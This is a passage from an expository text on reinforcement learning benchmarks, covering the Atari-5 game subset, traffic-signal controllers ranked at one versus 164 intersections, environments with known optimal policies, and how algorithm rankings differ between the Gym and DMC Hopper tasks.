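Aitchison and colleagues also tested each game alone, this time with an intercept in the regression. Zaxxon had the highest R², at 0.903, and Surround had the lowest, at 0.002. Zaxxon had a higher R² than Name This Game in this test, but it wasn't eligible for the one-game set because it isn't in Atari-5. The figure for Surround is less certain than the others because fewer than 40 of the 62 algorithms had scores for it.

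Pong was among the poor predictors because it has a low maximum score. A match ends when one side has 21 points, and a perfect 21–0 win is only 118 on the normalised scale. Most algorithms get close to that, so one with a median of 100 over the suite and one with a median of 2,000 can get similar scores on Pong. Surround and Tennis probably have the same problem.

Many algorithms do no better than random play on the hard-exploration games, so their scores there don't show which of them is stronger elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it receives any reward, and random play scores 0. The five games of Atari-5 don't predict results on hard-exploration games well, so Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing on hard-exploration games separately if exploration matters to the user.

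Tests of AI agents show a similar pattern. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing a small set of tasks that would rank agents in the same order as a full benchmark. Tasks of medium difficulty worked best. Rankings based on them had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, and 0.87 in the worst case, while the correlation for randomly chosen tasks fell as low as 0.54. Including hard tasks in proportion to their share of the benchmark made the prediction worse.

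Skiing is a more serious problem for the argument because it tends to put algorithms in the wrong order. Its scores correlated at about −0.5 with those on Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid, so algorithms that were good at those games tended to be worse at Skiing. The game gives its whole score at the end of the run. An agent can easily learn to race straight to the bottom and ignore the penalties for missed gates, which is better than many alternatives but far from the best strategy. In the model above, r(A, E) is large for Skiing and works against the algorithms that are stronger elsewhere.

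*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) took the scores of eight agents on all 57 games and found the ranking that agreed best with the games overall. In 15 of the games (26%), at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents (29%) were in a different order from the overall ranking. A random order would reverse 14 pairs on average, so even most of these 15 games probably contain some information about the overall ranking.

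### What a subset can guarantee

Aitchison and colleagues prove two propositions about scores based on a subset of games. They count one algorithm as strictly better than another if it does at least as well on every game and better on at least one. Ideally, the strictly better algorithm would always get the higher summary score.

**Proposition 1.** No score based on only some of the games can always rank a strictly better algorithm higher. Suppose algorithms a and b have equal scores on every game except z, which is outside the subset, and a does better on z. Then a is strictly better than b, but the subset score is the same for both because it doesn't use z.

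**Proposition 2.** If no weight is negative and algorithm a scores at least as high as algorithm b on every game, then a's weighted sum is at least as high as b's, because each term in it is at least as large as the matching term in b's. This remains true after the log transformation, because logarithms preserve the order of scores. The weights in Atari-5 are all positive, so it has this guarantee, which a more complicated predictor, such as a neural network, might lack.

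Proposition 2's guarantee covers only pairs in which one algorithm does at least as well as the other on all 57 games, where it is already fairly clear which is better. Usually each algorithm wins some games. The proposition doesn't rule out disagreement between the subset and the full suite in those cases, and how often they disagree depends on the data.

### Distant and close rivals

Aitchison and colleagues compare the predictions with the true medians for five well-known algorithms, all of which were in the data they used to fit the weights:

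| Algorithm | True median | Atari-5 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,041 | 2,091 |
| Agent57 | 1,975 | 1,817 |
| Ape-X | 434 | 475 |
| IQN | 237 | 215 |
| Rainbow | 227 | 225 |

MuZero's median is nine times Rainbow's, and the Atari-5 prediction separates them easily. Only two pairs in the table are within 5% of each other on the full suite. Atari-5 ranks MuZero and Agent57 in the right order, though it exaggerates the gap from 3% to 15%. It ranks IQN slightly behind Rainbow, but IQN is slightly ahead on the full suite.

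R² can be high despite such mistakes because it measures errors relative to the total spread of the data, which is wide here. The medians that Aitchison and colleagues list run from 56 to 2,041. But about half of them are between 100 and 240, where algorithms next to each other in the ranking differ by only 3% on average, much less than Atari-5's typical error of about 10%. If the errors are the same size in this middle group as elsewhere, Atari-5's R² within the group is only about 0.7. For Name This Game alone it is below zero, so guessing the group's average for every algorithm would be more accurate.

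The relative errors can also be turned into a rough chance of picking the better of two algorithms. The following figures assume that the prediction errors for the two algorithms are independent and follow a normal distribution:

| True gap between the medians | Name This Game | Seven DQN games | Atari-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 53% | 60% |
| 25% | 68% | 63% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% | 72% | 99% |
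| 100% | 92% | 84% | over 99% |

One well-chosen game is therefore quite reliable for picking the better algorithm when one is twice as good as the other, but not much better than a coin toss when they are 5% apart. Many papers modify an existing algorithm and report a modest gain, which is closer to 5% than to a doubling.

The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic for related algorithms. If two algorithms share most of their parts, a game that overstates one's overall performance may overstate the other's equally, and the errors will partly cancel when the two are compared. Aitchison and colleagues found something like this when they applied Atari-5 to a paper that was not in their data. The paper compared its own algorithm, C2D, with three others. The predictions were too low for all four, by 19% on average, but when the researchers expressed every score relative to Rainbow's,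 the average error for the other three fell to 6.7%.

Even so, the predictions put IQN and C51 in the wrong order. IQN's true median was 129, 18% higher than C51's 109, but the predicted medians were 95 for IQN and 96 for C51. Aitchison and colleagues reasonably point out that the paper's main conclusion would have been the same, since the predictions still ranked C2D above C51 and IQN and below Rainbow.

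The same comparison shows that the full suite does not reliably rank algorithms with similar scores either. Rainbow had the higher median in the C2D paper, 147 to IQN's 129, but IQN was ahead by 237 to 227 in the data behind Atari-5. Aitchison and colleagues attribute such differences to implementation details and game settings. For IQN and Rainbow, those details mattered more than whether the algorithms were tested on five games or 57.

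### Choosing the game in advance

Someone who wants to run only one game has to know which one to choose. Nothing in the rules of Name This Game, in which a diver protects treasure from an octopus, suggests that it would predict results on the whole suite better than Pong does. Aitchison and colleagues could identify it only because other researchers had already run dozens of algorithms on most of the 57 games. DQN's designers had no such data in 2013, and their seven games turned out to predict the suite less well than one good game does. A researcher with a new simulated robot or traffic simulator doesn't have such data either. A few trial runs can reveal whether a task has the same problem as Pong or Montezuma's Revenge, but they can't show whether algorithms would rank the same on it as on tasks that nobody has run.

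Searching through 3.8 million sets of games also tends to make the best set look better than it is, because with only 62 algorithms some sets will fit well partly by luck. Cross-validation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The 62 entries also aren't all distinct algorithms. They include the human reference player and several versions of the same algorithm, including three of plain DQN, so cross-validation may test a set of games on one version after fitting it to a very similar one.

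A new algorithm may not follow the pattern. Go-Explore doesn't, though it is only one counterexample. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 11 methods for predicting a language model's full benchmark results from a small sample of questions. Across 19 benchmarks, most of the methods did worse than taking a random sample and fitting a regression. All of them relied on the new model being similar to the old ones, and they became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them. This is a problem because researchers usually run comparisons to learn about a new algorithm.

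Publishing a standard subset also gives designers a reason to tune their algorithms to it. None of the algorithms in the Atari-5 data had been designed for these five games in particular. Once the five games are the official test, an improvement on Battle Zone matters more than an improvement on most other games, and the correlation with the full suite may weaken. Aitchison and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and advise researchers to develop and tune algorithms on three other games (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge) and to use Atari-5 only for the final results.

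*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing different tasks could significantly change the relative performance of algorithms on several common benchmarks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that random subsets of a suite often have a different winner from the full suite.

### Predicting 38 environments from three

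The games in the Atari suite have a lot in common. They all ran on the same console, and in each one the agent sees a screen and chooses from a short list of joystick moves. *Representative Subset Selection from RL Benchmarks* (Devgon, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tried the same method on a more varied collection: 26 Atari games, from a version of the suite that allows very little training, and 12 continuous-control tasks from DMC.

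The DMC tasks have no human reference score, so Devgon set 100 to the score of a PPO agent trained until it stopped improving. The goal was to predict each algorithm's median score over all 38 environments, weighted so that the two suites counted equally. The best set of three environments was Ms. Pac-Man and two DMC tasks, catching a ball in a cup and swinging up a pendulum. It predicted the median with an error of 6.59%, using about 8% of the compute needed to run all 38.

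This error is smaller than Atari-5's, with fewer environments and a wider range of tasks, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Devgon needed algorithms with scores in both suites and found only seven sets of results, two of which were for PPO. The regression fitted three weights to those seven points, and the search covered 8,436 combinations of environments. With so few points and so many combinations to choose from, a close fit could easily arise by chance.

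The error also rose steeply as Devgon removed environments, to 31% with two and 72% with the pendulum alone. In the Atari-5 study, the error only doubled when the set shrank from three games to one. In a separate test, the best single predictor was Hopper Stand (R² = 0.926), a task in which a one-legged robot must stay upright, but it was not in the winning set.

Devgon checked that the three environments ranked PPO, CURL and Dreamer in the same order as a published comparison. But the data used to choose the environments included all three algorithms, and Devgon acknowledges that this may have biased the check. Removing one of them would have left only six data points for the regression.

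## Traffic signals: one intersection against 164

Algorithm rankings can change within a single task, such as controlling the traffic lights at an intersection, as well as between different games like Battle Zone and Skiing. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared six signal controllers at one intersection in Germany and at 164 in Salt Lake City. The two rankings differed, mainly because a simple timer rose from fifth place in Germany to first in Salt Lake City.

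### One name for many environments

To run an experiment on traffic signal control, a researcher has to choose a specific intersection, with a particular number of lanes and a particular flow of vehicles. Jayawardana and colleagues use the term "task underspecification" for letting one such environment, or a few, stand for the whole family that a task's name covers. They point to the same practice in other fields, where researchers have tested methods for planning chemotherapy on one generic model of how cancer progresses, and methods for optimising chemical reactions on simulated instruments that make no errors.

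Jayawardana and colleagues define the performance of an algorithm R over the whole family as:

E(R) = Σ s(R, i) × p(i)

Here s(R, i) is R's normalised score in environment i, p(i) is the importance of that environment, and the sum runs over every environment in the family. The weights p(i) define the target distribution, as they do in a generalized environment, and Jayawardana and colleagues assume that the user can supply them.

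Suppose a city has three types of intersection, making up 60%, 30% and 10% of its intersections. A controller causes 0.8, 1.0 and 3.0 times as much delay as a reference controller at these types, respectively. Its overall score is 0.48 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.08, slightly worse than the reference, although it does at least as well at 90% of the intersections. Because a few bad failures can decide the result, Jayawardana and colleagues recommend also plotting the whole distribution of scores.

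The algorithm learns from scratch in every environment, so the formula doesn't measure how well a trained controller performs in a new one. Other studies have examined this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a controller that learned from one pattern of journeys through an intersection. It did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones. In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) simulated 16,334 intersections from ten US cities. The task was to drive some of the cars in a way that reduced emissions from the traffic as a whole, and popular multi-agent algorithms struggled to learn policies that worked across scenarios.

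### The six controllers

The controllers in the 2022 experiment came from RESCO, a benchmark that Ault and Sharon (2021) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*. RESCO runs on the traffic simulator SUMO and has six tasks, set in the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. By default, a controller selects which traffic movements get a green light every ten seconds.

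Two of the six controllers don't learn. The fixed-time controller repeats a preset cycle, which Jayawardana and colleagues fine-tuned. Max pressure gives the green light to the movements whose queues are longest compared with the queues on the roads they lead into.

The other four are reinforcement learning algorithms. IDQN trains a separate DQN agent for each intersection. IPPO uses almost the same neural network but trains it with PPO. MPLight is a version of DQN that observes pressure and is rewarded for reducing it. MPLight* also observes the more detailed traffic data that IDQN uses.

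For the family of environments, Jayawardana and colleagues collected data on 345 intersections in Salt Lake City. They described each one by six features: the number of lanes, their length, the speed limit, the inflow of vehicles, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. This gave 164 distinct intersections, which they weighted by how often each occurs in the city. The score was the average delay per vehicle, normalised so that an untuned fixed-time controller scores 1 and lower is better. For comparison, they also ran the six controllers at a single RESCO intersection in Ingolstadt. Jayawardana and colleagues give both rankings in their slides:

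| Controller | Learns? | Rank at one intersection in Ingolstadt | Rank over 164 intersections in Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | No | 5 | 1 |
| Max pressure | No | 1 | 2 |
| IDQN | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| MPLight | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| MPLight* | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| IPPO | Yes | 4 | 6 |

IPPO scored 0.84 in Ingolstadt, better than the untuned timer. In Salt Lake City it scored about 1.7, much worse than the untuned timer and the worst of the six controllers. Both controllers without learning did significantly better than all four learned ones. The learned controllers' scores also varied more from one intersection to another.

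### How much of the change is due to the intersections

Ten of the 15 pairs of controllers are in the same order in both rankings. Four of the five reversals involve the fixed-time controller, and the fifth is between IPPO and MPLight*. Max pressure had already beaten every learned controller in Ingolstadt, so the main new finding from Salt Lake City is that a well-set fixed-time controller beats them too.

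Tuning may explain part of the timer's rise. In RESCO, the fixed-time controller uses the timings that came with the traffic scenario. If Jayawardana and colleagues kept those timings in Ingolstadt but tuned them in Salt Lake City, the timer would have moved up even with identical intersections. They describe no similar tuning for the learned controllers. Ault and Sharon had used the same hyperparameters in every scenario and took IPPO's from a library's defaults for Atari. Jayawardana and colleagues reply that anyone can easily tune a timer on an ordinary computer. That is an advantage for a city choosing a controller, but it doesn't show that the learned controllers would still lose after equal tuning.

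The Ingolstadt intersection is also not one of the 164, so the comparison changes the city as well as the number of intersections. It doesn't show how often testing on one random intersection in Salt Lake City would give the wrong ranking for the city.

Even at the Ingolstadt intersection, the two experiments ranked the algorithms differently. In Ault and Sharon's results, IPPO was the best learned controller, with an average delay of 19.9 seconds, compared with 21.5 for IDQN and 28.3 for MPLight*, while plain MPLight failed to converge. In the 2022 rerun, both IDQN and MPLight did better than IPPO, and MPLight* came last. The rankings probably differ because Ault and Sharon reported each algorithm's best training episode, which they warned was misleading for IPPO because it was unstable. Over the last ten episodes, they found that IDQN did best on five of the six RESCO tasks.

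The RESCO results contain a cleaner example of a ranking that changes with the intersection. IPPO was the worst of the learned controllers at the single intersection in Cologne, where its delay was 55.1 seconds and IDQN's was 26.1, but it was the best at another intersection in the same study with the same hyperparameters.

Jayawardana and colleagues say their results should not count as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals. Other comparisons have favoured it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, a learned controller reduced delays by 11% to 31% compared with an optimised controller that responds to detected vehicles, but that study also used only one intersection.

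Testing on a few road networks is still common. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested a controller that plans with a learned model of traffic. In every accident or breakdown scenario they tried, it had shorter average travel times than max pressure, a fixed-time controller and five reinforcement learning controllers. However, they used only two networks, a regular grid and a more varied one with 21 intersections. One network was enough to test whether the learned model contributed to the result. When they replaced it with conventional traffic models on the varied network, keeping the measurements, planner and objective the same, travel times rose by 31% to 34%. This is good evidence that the learned model helps on that network, but much weaker evidence about how the controller would rank on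 others.

### Variants of standard control tasks

Jayawardana and colleagues found similar effects in simulated control tasks. They made five variants each of Pendulum, Quad and Swimmer. The pendulums differed in mass and length. The variants of Quad, in which a quadcopter flies through an obstacle course, differed in obstacle length. The variants of Swimmer, a three-link robot in a viscous fluid, differed in link size. After checking that every variant was solvable, they trained three algorithms separately on each: PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and TD3, an actor-critic method.

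PPO and TRPO did equally well on one Quad course, but PPO scored about 0.75 higher on another, on a scale where 1 means finishing the course. PPO also failed completely on some variants. It kept crashing into the same obstacle on two of the five Quad courses, never swung one pendulum upright, and never got one swimmer to the goal. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that the reward may be partly responsible. The pendulum's reward penalizes high torque, and a penalty that suits the standard pendulum may be too harsh for a heavier one.

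Five variants are too few to represent a family, so the researchers also built larger ones by combining different values of gravity, mass and other physical properties. They gave every variant equal weight and tested four algorithms on each task:

| Task | Variants | Standard version | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 576 | All four tied at the maximum | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
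| Half-cheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

Only the pendulum result would lead a reader to choose the wrong winner. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, TRPO's score fell considerably over the family, but it stayed in second place, and the only change in order was between third and fourth. On cartpole, a pole-balancing task, no pair of algorithms changed places. The standard version is so easy that it can't separate them, much like Pong in the Atari suite. The family did separate them: PPO solved 61% of the variants optimally and TRPO 56%, while about 17% were too hard for all four algorithms. (ARS, which came last, is a simple random-search method.)

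These families are rather arbitrary. Gravity in the cartpole variants ranges from about 1% of the Earth's to twice the Earth's, and probably no user would care about all of these equally. When Jayawardana and colleagues replaced the equal weights with five random sets of weights, PPO was the best algorithm on cartpole under one set and the worst under another. A ranking over a family therefore also depends on the choice of weights, although that choice is at least explicit. The Salt Lake City weights are better grounded because they come from a real city. But weighting by frequency treats a quiet intersection and a busy one alike, and a traffic engineer might prefer to weight by the number of vehicles.

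Testing on several tasks does not remove the problem. Jayawardana and colleagues made small suites by taking one variant each of pendulum, half-cheetah and a continuous version of Mountain Car. They note on their poster that families of 180, 120 and 120 variants give about 2.6 million possible suites (180 × 120 × 120). SAC came first in 43% of them, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%.

Jayawardana and colleagues stress that different variants can rank the algorithms completely differently. Their figures are still fairly reassuring about the standard versions, which rank the algorithms SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3, the same order as the average ranks over all the suites (2.0, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1). The standard suite happened to give the typical ranking, but someone who picked three variants at random would have found a winner other than SAC more often than not.

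### Estimating the result for a family from a sample

Training every algorithm in every environment is often too expensive. With four learned controllers and 164 intersections, it takes 656 training runs even with one seed each. A researcher would ideally run only the environments that contribute most to the total, but an environment's contribution is s(R, i) × p(i), and nobody knows s(R, i) before training there. Jayawardana and colleagues tried three ways around this:

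- Draw environments at random according to their weights, allowing repeats, and average the scores.
- Draw them without repeats, and weight each score by p(i), rescaled so that the weights in the sample add up to 1.
- Use k-means clustering to group environments with similar features. Then train in the real environment nearest the centre of each group, and give its score the weight of the whole group.

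Clustering generally worked best. In the traffic experiment, it gave reasonably accurate estimates once the sample was about half the size of the family. Random draws with repeats gave estimates that were about right on average but varied a lot. Random draws without repeats did well on the three control tasks, where all the weights were equal, but poorly in the traffic experiment.

A likely reason for the poor result is that the method without repeats uses the weights twice. A common intersection is more likely to enter the sample, and its score then also gets a larger weight. The researchers' further tests fit this explanation. The method overrated the controllers when the researchers gave low weights to the intersections where controllers failed, and underrated them when those intersections got high weights.

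Sampling half the family is only a modest reduction, but larger families may need a smaller fraction. If intersections are drawn at random with repeats allowed, the standard error of the estimate is σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and k is the number of draws. The formula doesn't include the size of the family. If σ were 0.8, 82 draws would give a standard error of 0.09, whether the city had 164 intersections or 10,000. Jayawardana and colleagues recommend random draws with repeats when environments have many features, because k-means works less well in those cases.

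### Systems with a known optimal policy

Even scores for every intersection don't measure how much better a controller could be. A controller that causes 5% less delay than an untuned timer may be close to the best possible at one intersection and far from it at another. For most realistic tasks, researchers can't compute the optimal policy to find out.

Ibrahim and colleagues get around this by building each environment around an optimal policy, a method they call stochastic converse optimality. Normally, one starts with the dynamics and costs and tries to find the best policy. Ibrahim and colleagues instead choose the costs and the optimal value function, which gives the lowest expected discounted cost from each state. They then work out dynamics for which that function really is optimal. Their systems have the form:

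next state = f(s) + g(s)a + w

Here s is the state, a is the action and w is random noise. The function f describes what the system does without control, and g describes how the action affects it.

A made-up case with one state variable shows how this works. Let g = 1 and the discount factor γ = 0.9. Let each step cost 1.1s² + 1.8a², and choose 2s² as the optimal value, apart from a constant that accounts for the noise. In this case, the theory requires that

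(2 − 1.1)s² = H f(s)², where H = γ / (1/2 + γ/1.8) = 0.9

So f(s)² = s², and one solution is f(s) = s. The optimal action is then −s/2. We can check this without noise. The current step costs 1.1s² + 1.8(s/2)² = 1.55s². The next state is s/2, and its discounted value is 0.9 × 2(s/2)² = 0.45s². The total is 2s², as intended.

Other solutions are f(s) = −s and functions that equal s in some states and −s in others, so the same costs and value function fit many different systems. With more state variables, f can also include rotations that depend on the state, which make the dynamics nonlinear while the optimum is still known. Ibrahim and colleagues use this to generate systems that resemble jointed robot arms and wheeled vehicles. They can vary the number of joints, the noise and the strength of the controls.

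A test on these systems can measure the optimality gap, which is the extra cost of a learned policy divided by the optimal cost. Ibrahim and colleagues tested five algorithms, of which three are shown here with their average gaps:

| Algorithm | Arm, random starts | Arm, one fixed start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |

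On the arm, TD3 was the best of the five algorithms with random starting states and the worst with a fixed one. Its lead with random starts may be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval (36 to 86) overlaps PPO's (49 to 845). PPO's lead over TD3 with a fixed start is much clearer, with intervals of 37 to 96 for PPO and 761 to 2,690 for TD3. PPO also did best on the vehicle, but it had considerably more training there than SAC or TD3, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result.

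Knowing the optimal cost shows how good the best algorithm is, though it doesn't change which algorithm is best in a single environment, because the optimum is the same for all of them. PPO's gap of 16 on the vehicle means its policy had about 17 times the optimal cost, whereas an ordinary benchmark would have shown only that PPO was far ahead. In a family of environments, the gap also helps distinguish a variant in which every policy has a high cost from one in which the algorithm learned badly.

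The method covers only some systems. Ibrahim and colleagues assume quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and caution that an algorithm that does well under these assumptions may not do well without them. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of noise, to systems whose optimal policy changes abruptly between states, and to tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. For these partly observed tasks, it defines the optimum using only the information available to the agent, since otherwise the effect of missing information would be counted as poor learning.

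They also propose sampling many generated systems to see whether an algorithm stays reliable as the environment varies. Weighting is again a problem. Salt Lake City has a certain number of intersections of each type, but generated arms and vehicles have no natural frequencies, so the researcher has to decide how much each one counts.

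## Hopper: the same robot in two suites

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and making it hop forward is a standard task in both Gym and DMC. Voelcker and colleagues trained SAC and two model-based methods on each version. The model-based methods did at least as well as SAC in Gym, but on DMC they earned no reward, while SAC made some progress.

### How the two versions differ

In Gym, the robot moves in a two-dimensional world and has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. The agent controls it by applying a torque at each of the three joints between them. The official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, gives this reward for each step:

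reward = 1 (if the robot is healthy) + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared actions)

"Healthy" mostly means upright. The torso must stay above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. The robot starts upright, with its torso at about 1.25 metres. If it stops being healthy, the episode ends and a new one begins. Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Voelcker and colleagues list three important changes in the DMC version:

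- The torso has an extra link, which adds a fourth joint for the agent to control.
- The reward for each step is always between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return over 1,000 steps is 1,000.
- The episode continues for all 1,000 steps even if the robot falls over.

The starting position may matter too. The robotics simulator ManiSkill has an adaptation of the DMC task in which the robot starts with a random rotation and random joint positions, so the agent often has to get the robot up before it can hop.

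The rule about falls makes the reward sparser on DMC, where a smaller share of the agent's steps earn anything. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) gives an average return of about 19 for random play in Gym, which the robot would also earn by standing still for 19 steps. Suppose an untrained agent falls after 20 steps. In Gym, 1,000 steps of training contain about 50 attempts, and nearly every step earns some reward. Any action that delays the fall by a step or two raises the return, so the agent can improve gradually. On DMC, 1,000 steps contain one attempt, followed by 980 steps on the ground with a reward of 0. The agent learns very little about hopping from those 980 steps unless it happens to get up.

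Early termination also penalizes falling, because the agent loses the reward it could have collected in the rest of the episode.

### Three algorithms in three conditions

Both model-based methods in the experiment build on SAC. MBPO is a Dyna-style method that trains SAC on transitions generated by a learned model. ALM learns a compressed description of the state, a model that makes predictions in terms of that description, and a policy, all with a single objective. Voelcker and colleagues ran each algorithm with 30 seeds and added a third condition, the Gym version without early termination:

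| Condition | SAC | MBPO | ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Solves the task | Matches or beats SAC | Matches or beats SAC |
| Gym without early termination | About the same as before | Struggles | About the same as before |
| DMC | Struggles, but makes some progress | No reward | No reward |

The Gym results suggest that adding a learned model to SAC helps, or at least does no harm, while the DMC results suggest that it ruins its performance. Voelcker and colleagues point out that neither the scores nor the ranking carried over between the suites, whereas the ranking of image classifiers on ImageNet held on a new test set.

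The middle condition, Gym without early termination, tests whether early termination accounts for most of the gap between the suites. It doesn't for SAC and ALM, whose returns in Gym were similar with and without it, but it remains a plausible explanation for MBPO, which had trouble even in Gym once early termination was removed.

However, the test doesn't completely rule out early termination as a factor for SAC and ALM either. In the modified Gym version, the robot still starts upright and earns a bonus for each step it stays up, so the agent gets useful feedback at the start of every episode. Long stretches on the ground may do more harm where reward is harder to find. Checking this would require a fourth condition, DMC with early termination, which the experiment did not include.

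### A model-based method that does better on DMC

Some model-based methods do well on DMC's Hopper, so the failure of MBPO and ALM does not apply to model-based methods in general. Voelcker and colleagues mention TD-MPC2, which succeeds there without early termination. The algorithm learns a compressed model of the environment and uses it to plan (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023, *TD-MPC2*). Hansen, Su and Wang used one set of hyperparameters for 104 continuous-control tasks.

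Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 and four other algorithms on both Hoppers with 10 seeds each. They also included a second DMC task, in which the same robot only has to stand. These are the average returns at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Gym, hopping | DMC, hopping | DMC, standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 3,511 | 87 | 670 |
| PPO | 3,022 | 10 | 128 |
| MR.Q | 2,692 | 251 | 951 |
| DreamerV3 | 2,666 | 116 | 747 |
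| TD-MPC2 | 2,081 | 425 | 952 |

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are model-based, and the other three are model-free. TD-MPC2 came last in Gym and first on DMC. Eight of the ten pairs of algorithms rank in opposite orders on the two hopping tasks. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because most of the 95% confidence intervals in Gym overlap. The reversal between TD7 and TD-MPC2 is clear, though, because their intervals don't overlap in either suite. In Gym, the intervals are 3,245 to 3,746 for TD7 and 1,233 to 2,916 for TD-MPC2. On DMC, they are 25 to 160 for TD7 and 368 to 500 for TD-MPC2.

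The two DMC tasks rank the five algorithms in the same order, although TD-MPC2 and MR.Q are nearly tied at standing. For this robot, two goals in one suite gave much more similar rankings than the same goal in two suites. PPO's scores suggest why. It hops well in Gym but can barely stand on DMC, so it rarely gets as far as learning to hop there.

The algorithms' histories may explain part of the pattern. All the algorithms that Voelcker and colleagues tested were first published with results on Gym, and their code already handled early termination. Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD7 with hyperparameters suggested for Gym, and they needed a separate branch of TD-MPC2's code to run it there. MBPO, ALM and TD7 did better relative to their rivals on Gym, while TD-MPC2 did better relative to its rivals on DMC. Environment overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in what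 the two tasks require. Voelcker and colleagues moderately tuned MBPO and ALM on DMC without success, so hyperparameters are probably not the whole explanation.

### DIAYN: movements in Gym, poses on DMC

The choice of suite can also change what kind of behaviour an algorithm learns. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, a method for learning a set of skills without any reward from the environment. It works as follows:

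1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a skill z at random. The policy receives z as an input along with the state.
2. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each state s the probability q(z|s) that the agent is performing skill z.
3. The agent receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking z in the first place.
4. The discriminator learns to guess the skill more accurately, while the policy learns to visit states that make the skill easier to guess.

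With 20 equally likely skills, log p(z) is about −3.0. The agent therefore gets a reward of about 3.0 if the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 1, 2.3 if that probability is 1/2, and 0 if it is 1/20, the same as a random guess.

In Gym, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the Hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on DMC with 20 skills and published pictures of eight of them. In almost all of these, the robot moved into a pose within 50 to 100 steps and then stayed still.

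This makes sense given DIAYN's reward, which depends on how recognisable a state is and not on movement. A robot lying on the ground with its leg bent at a certain angle is easy to recognise, and it can stay there without effort. If it reaches the pose after 100 steps and earns 3.0 in each of the remaining 900, it collects at least 90% of the highest possible reward from the discriminator.

In Gym, lying down ends the episode. A skill that falls after 50 steps can earn a reward of at most 150, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps can earn 3,000. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to make its skills recognisable while the torso is nearly vertical, which leaves little room for different poses. A one-legged robot also has to keep correcting its balance. Varying speed is a good way to make skills distinguishable here, because the observations include the velocities of the robot's parts.

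Early termination has this effect only because of a choice in DIAYN's design. The reward includes the term log p(z), which doesn't depend on the policy. Without this term, the reward would never be above zero, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues kept it partly because it encourages the agent to stay alive. They add that designers can remove it for tasks such as Mountain Car, where the episode should end quickly. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that early termination is part of what makes DIAYN work as intended, and that researchers should discuss such dependencies when they present an algorithm.

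DIAYN succeeded at its own objective on DMC, since the poses were mostly distinct, but they seem less useful than hopping or balancing as a starting point for later tasks. The evidence here is weaker than for the other three algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues compared the behaviour by eye, using pictures from one run, and they describe no test of DIAYN in Gym without early termination. Their explanation fits the reward well, but the extra joint and other differences between the suites may have contributed.

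### Are the two Hoppers simply different problems?

Voelcker and colleagues propose a core requirement for benchmarks: an algorithm that performs well in one environment should also do well in others with similar objectives. This is the class claim, stated as a requirement. The Hoppers fail it for every algorithm in the experiment.

Voelcker and colleagues accept that, on a narrow reading, their results "might not be too surprising", because the two Hoppers have different joints, observations, rewards and rules for ending an episode. But they argue that researchers use the Hopper as a stand-in for a wider set of problems, and that differences like these should not matter so much if the goal is a general learning algorithm.

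If the two Hoppers are too different for results to carry over, a four-legged robot is presumably even more different from Gym's Hopper. This reply works well against anyone who treats a result on Gym's Hopper as evidence about legged robots in general. Someone who makes the objection can keep the claim about Gym's Hopper, but has to give up the claim about legged robots in general or say which other environments are similar enough.

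The requirement seems too strict a basis for criticizing the algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues knew of no algorithm that scored much above 500 out of 1,000 on DMC's Hopper, and an algorithm can be good without solving every harder version of a task. Comparing algorithms only requires that the better algorithm on one version is usually the better one on the other. The two Hoppers fail this weaker requirement too. But Voelcker and colleagues chose this single pair of environments to illustrate a problem, so it can't show how common such failures are.

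### Describing environments by what can be measured

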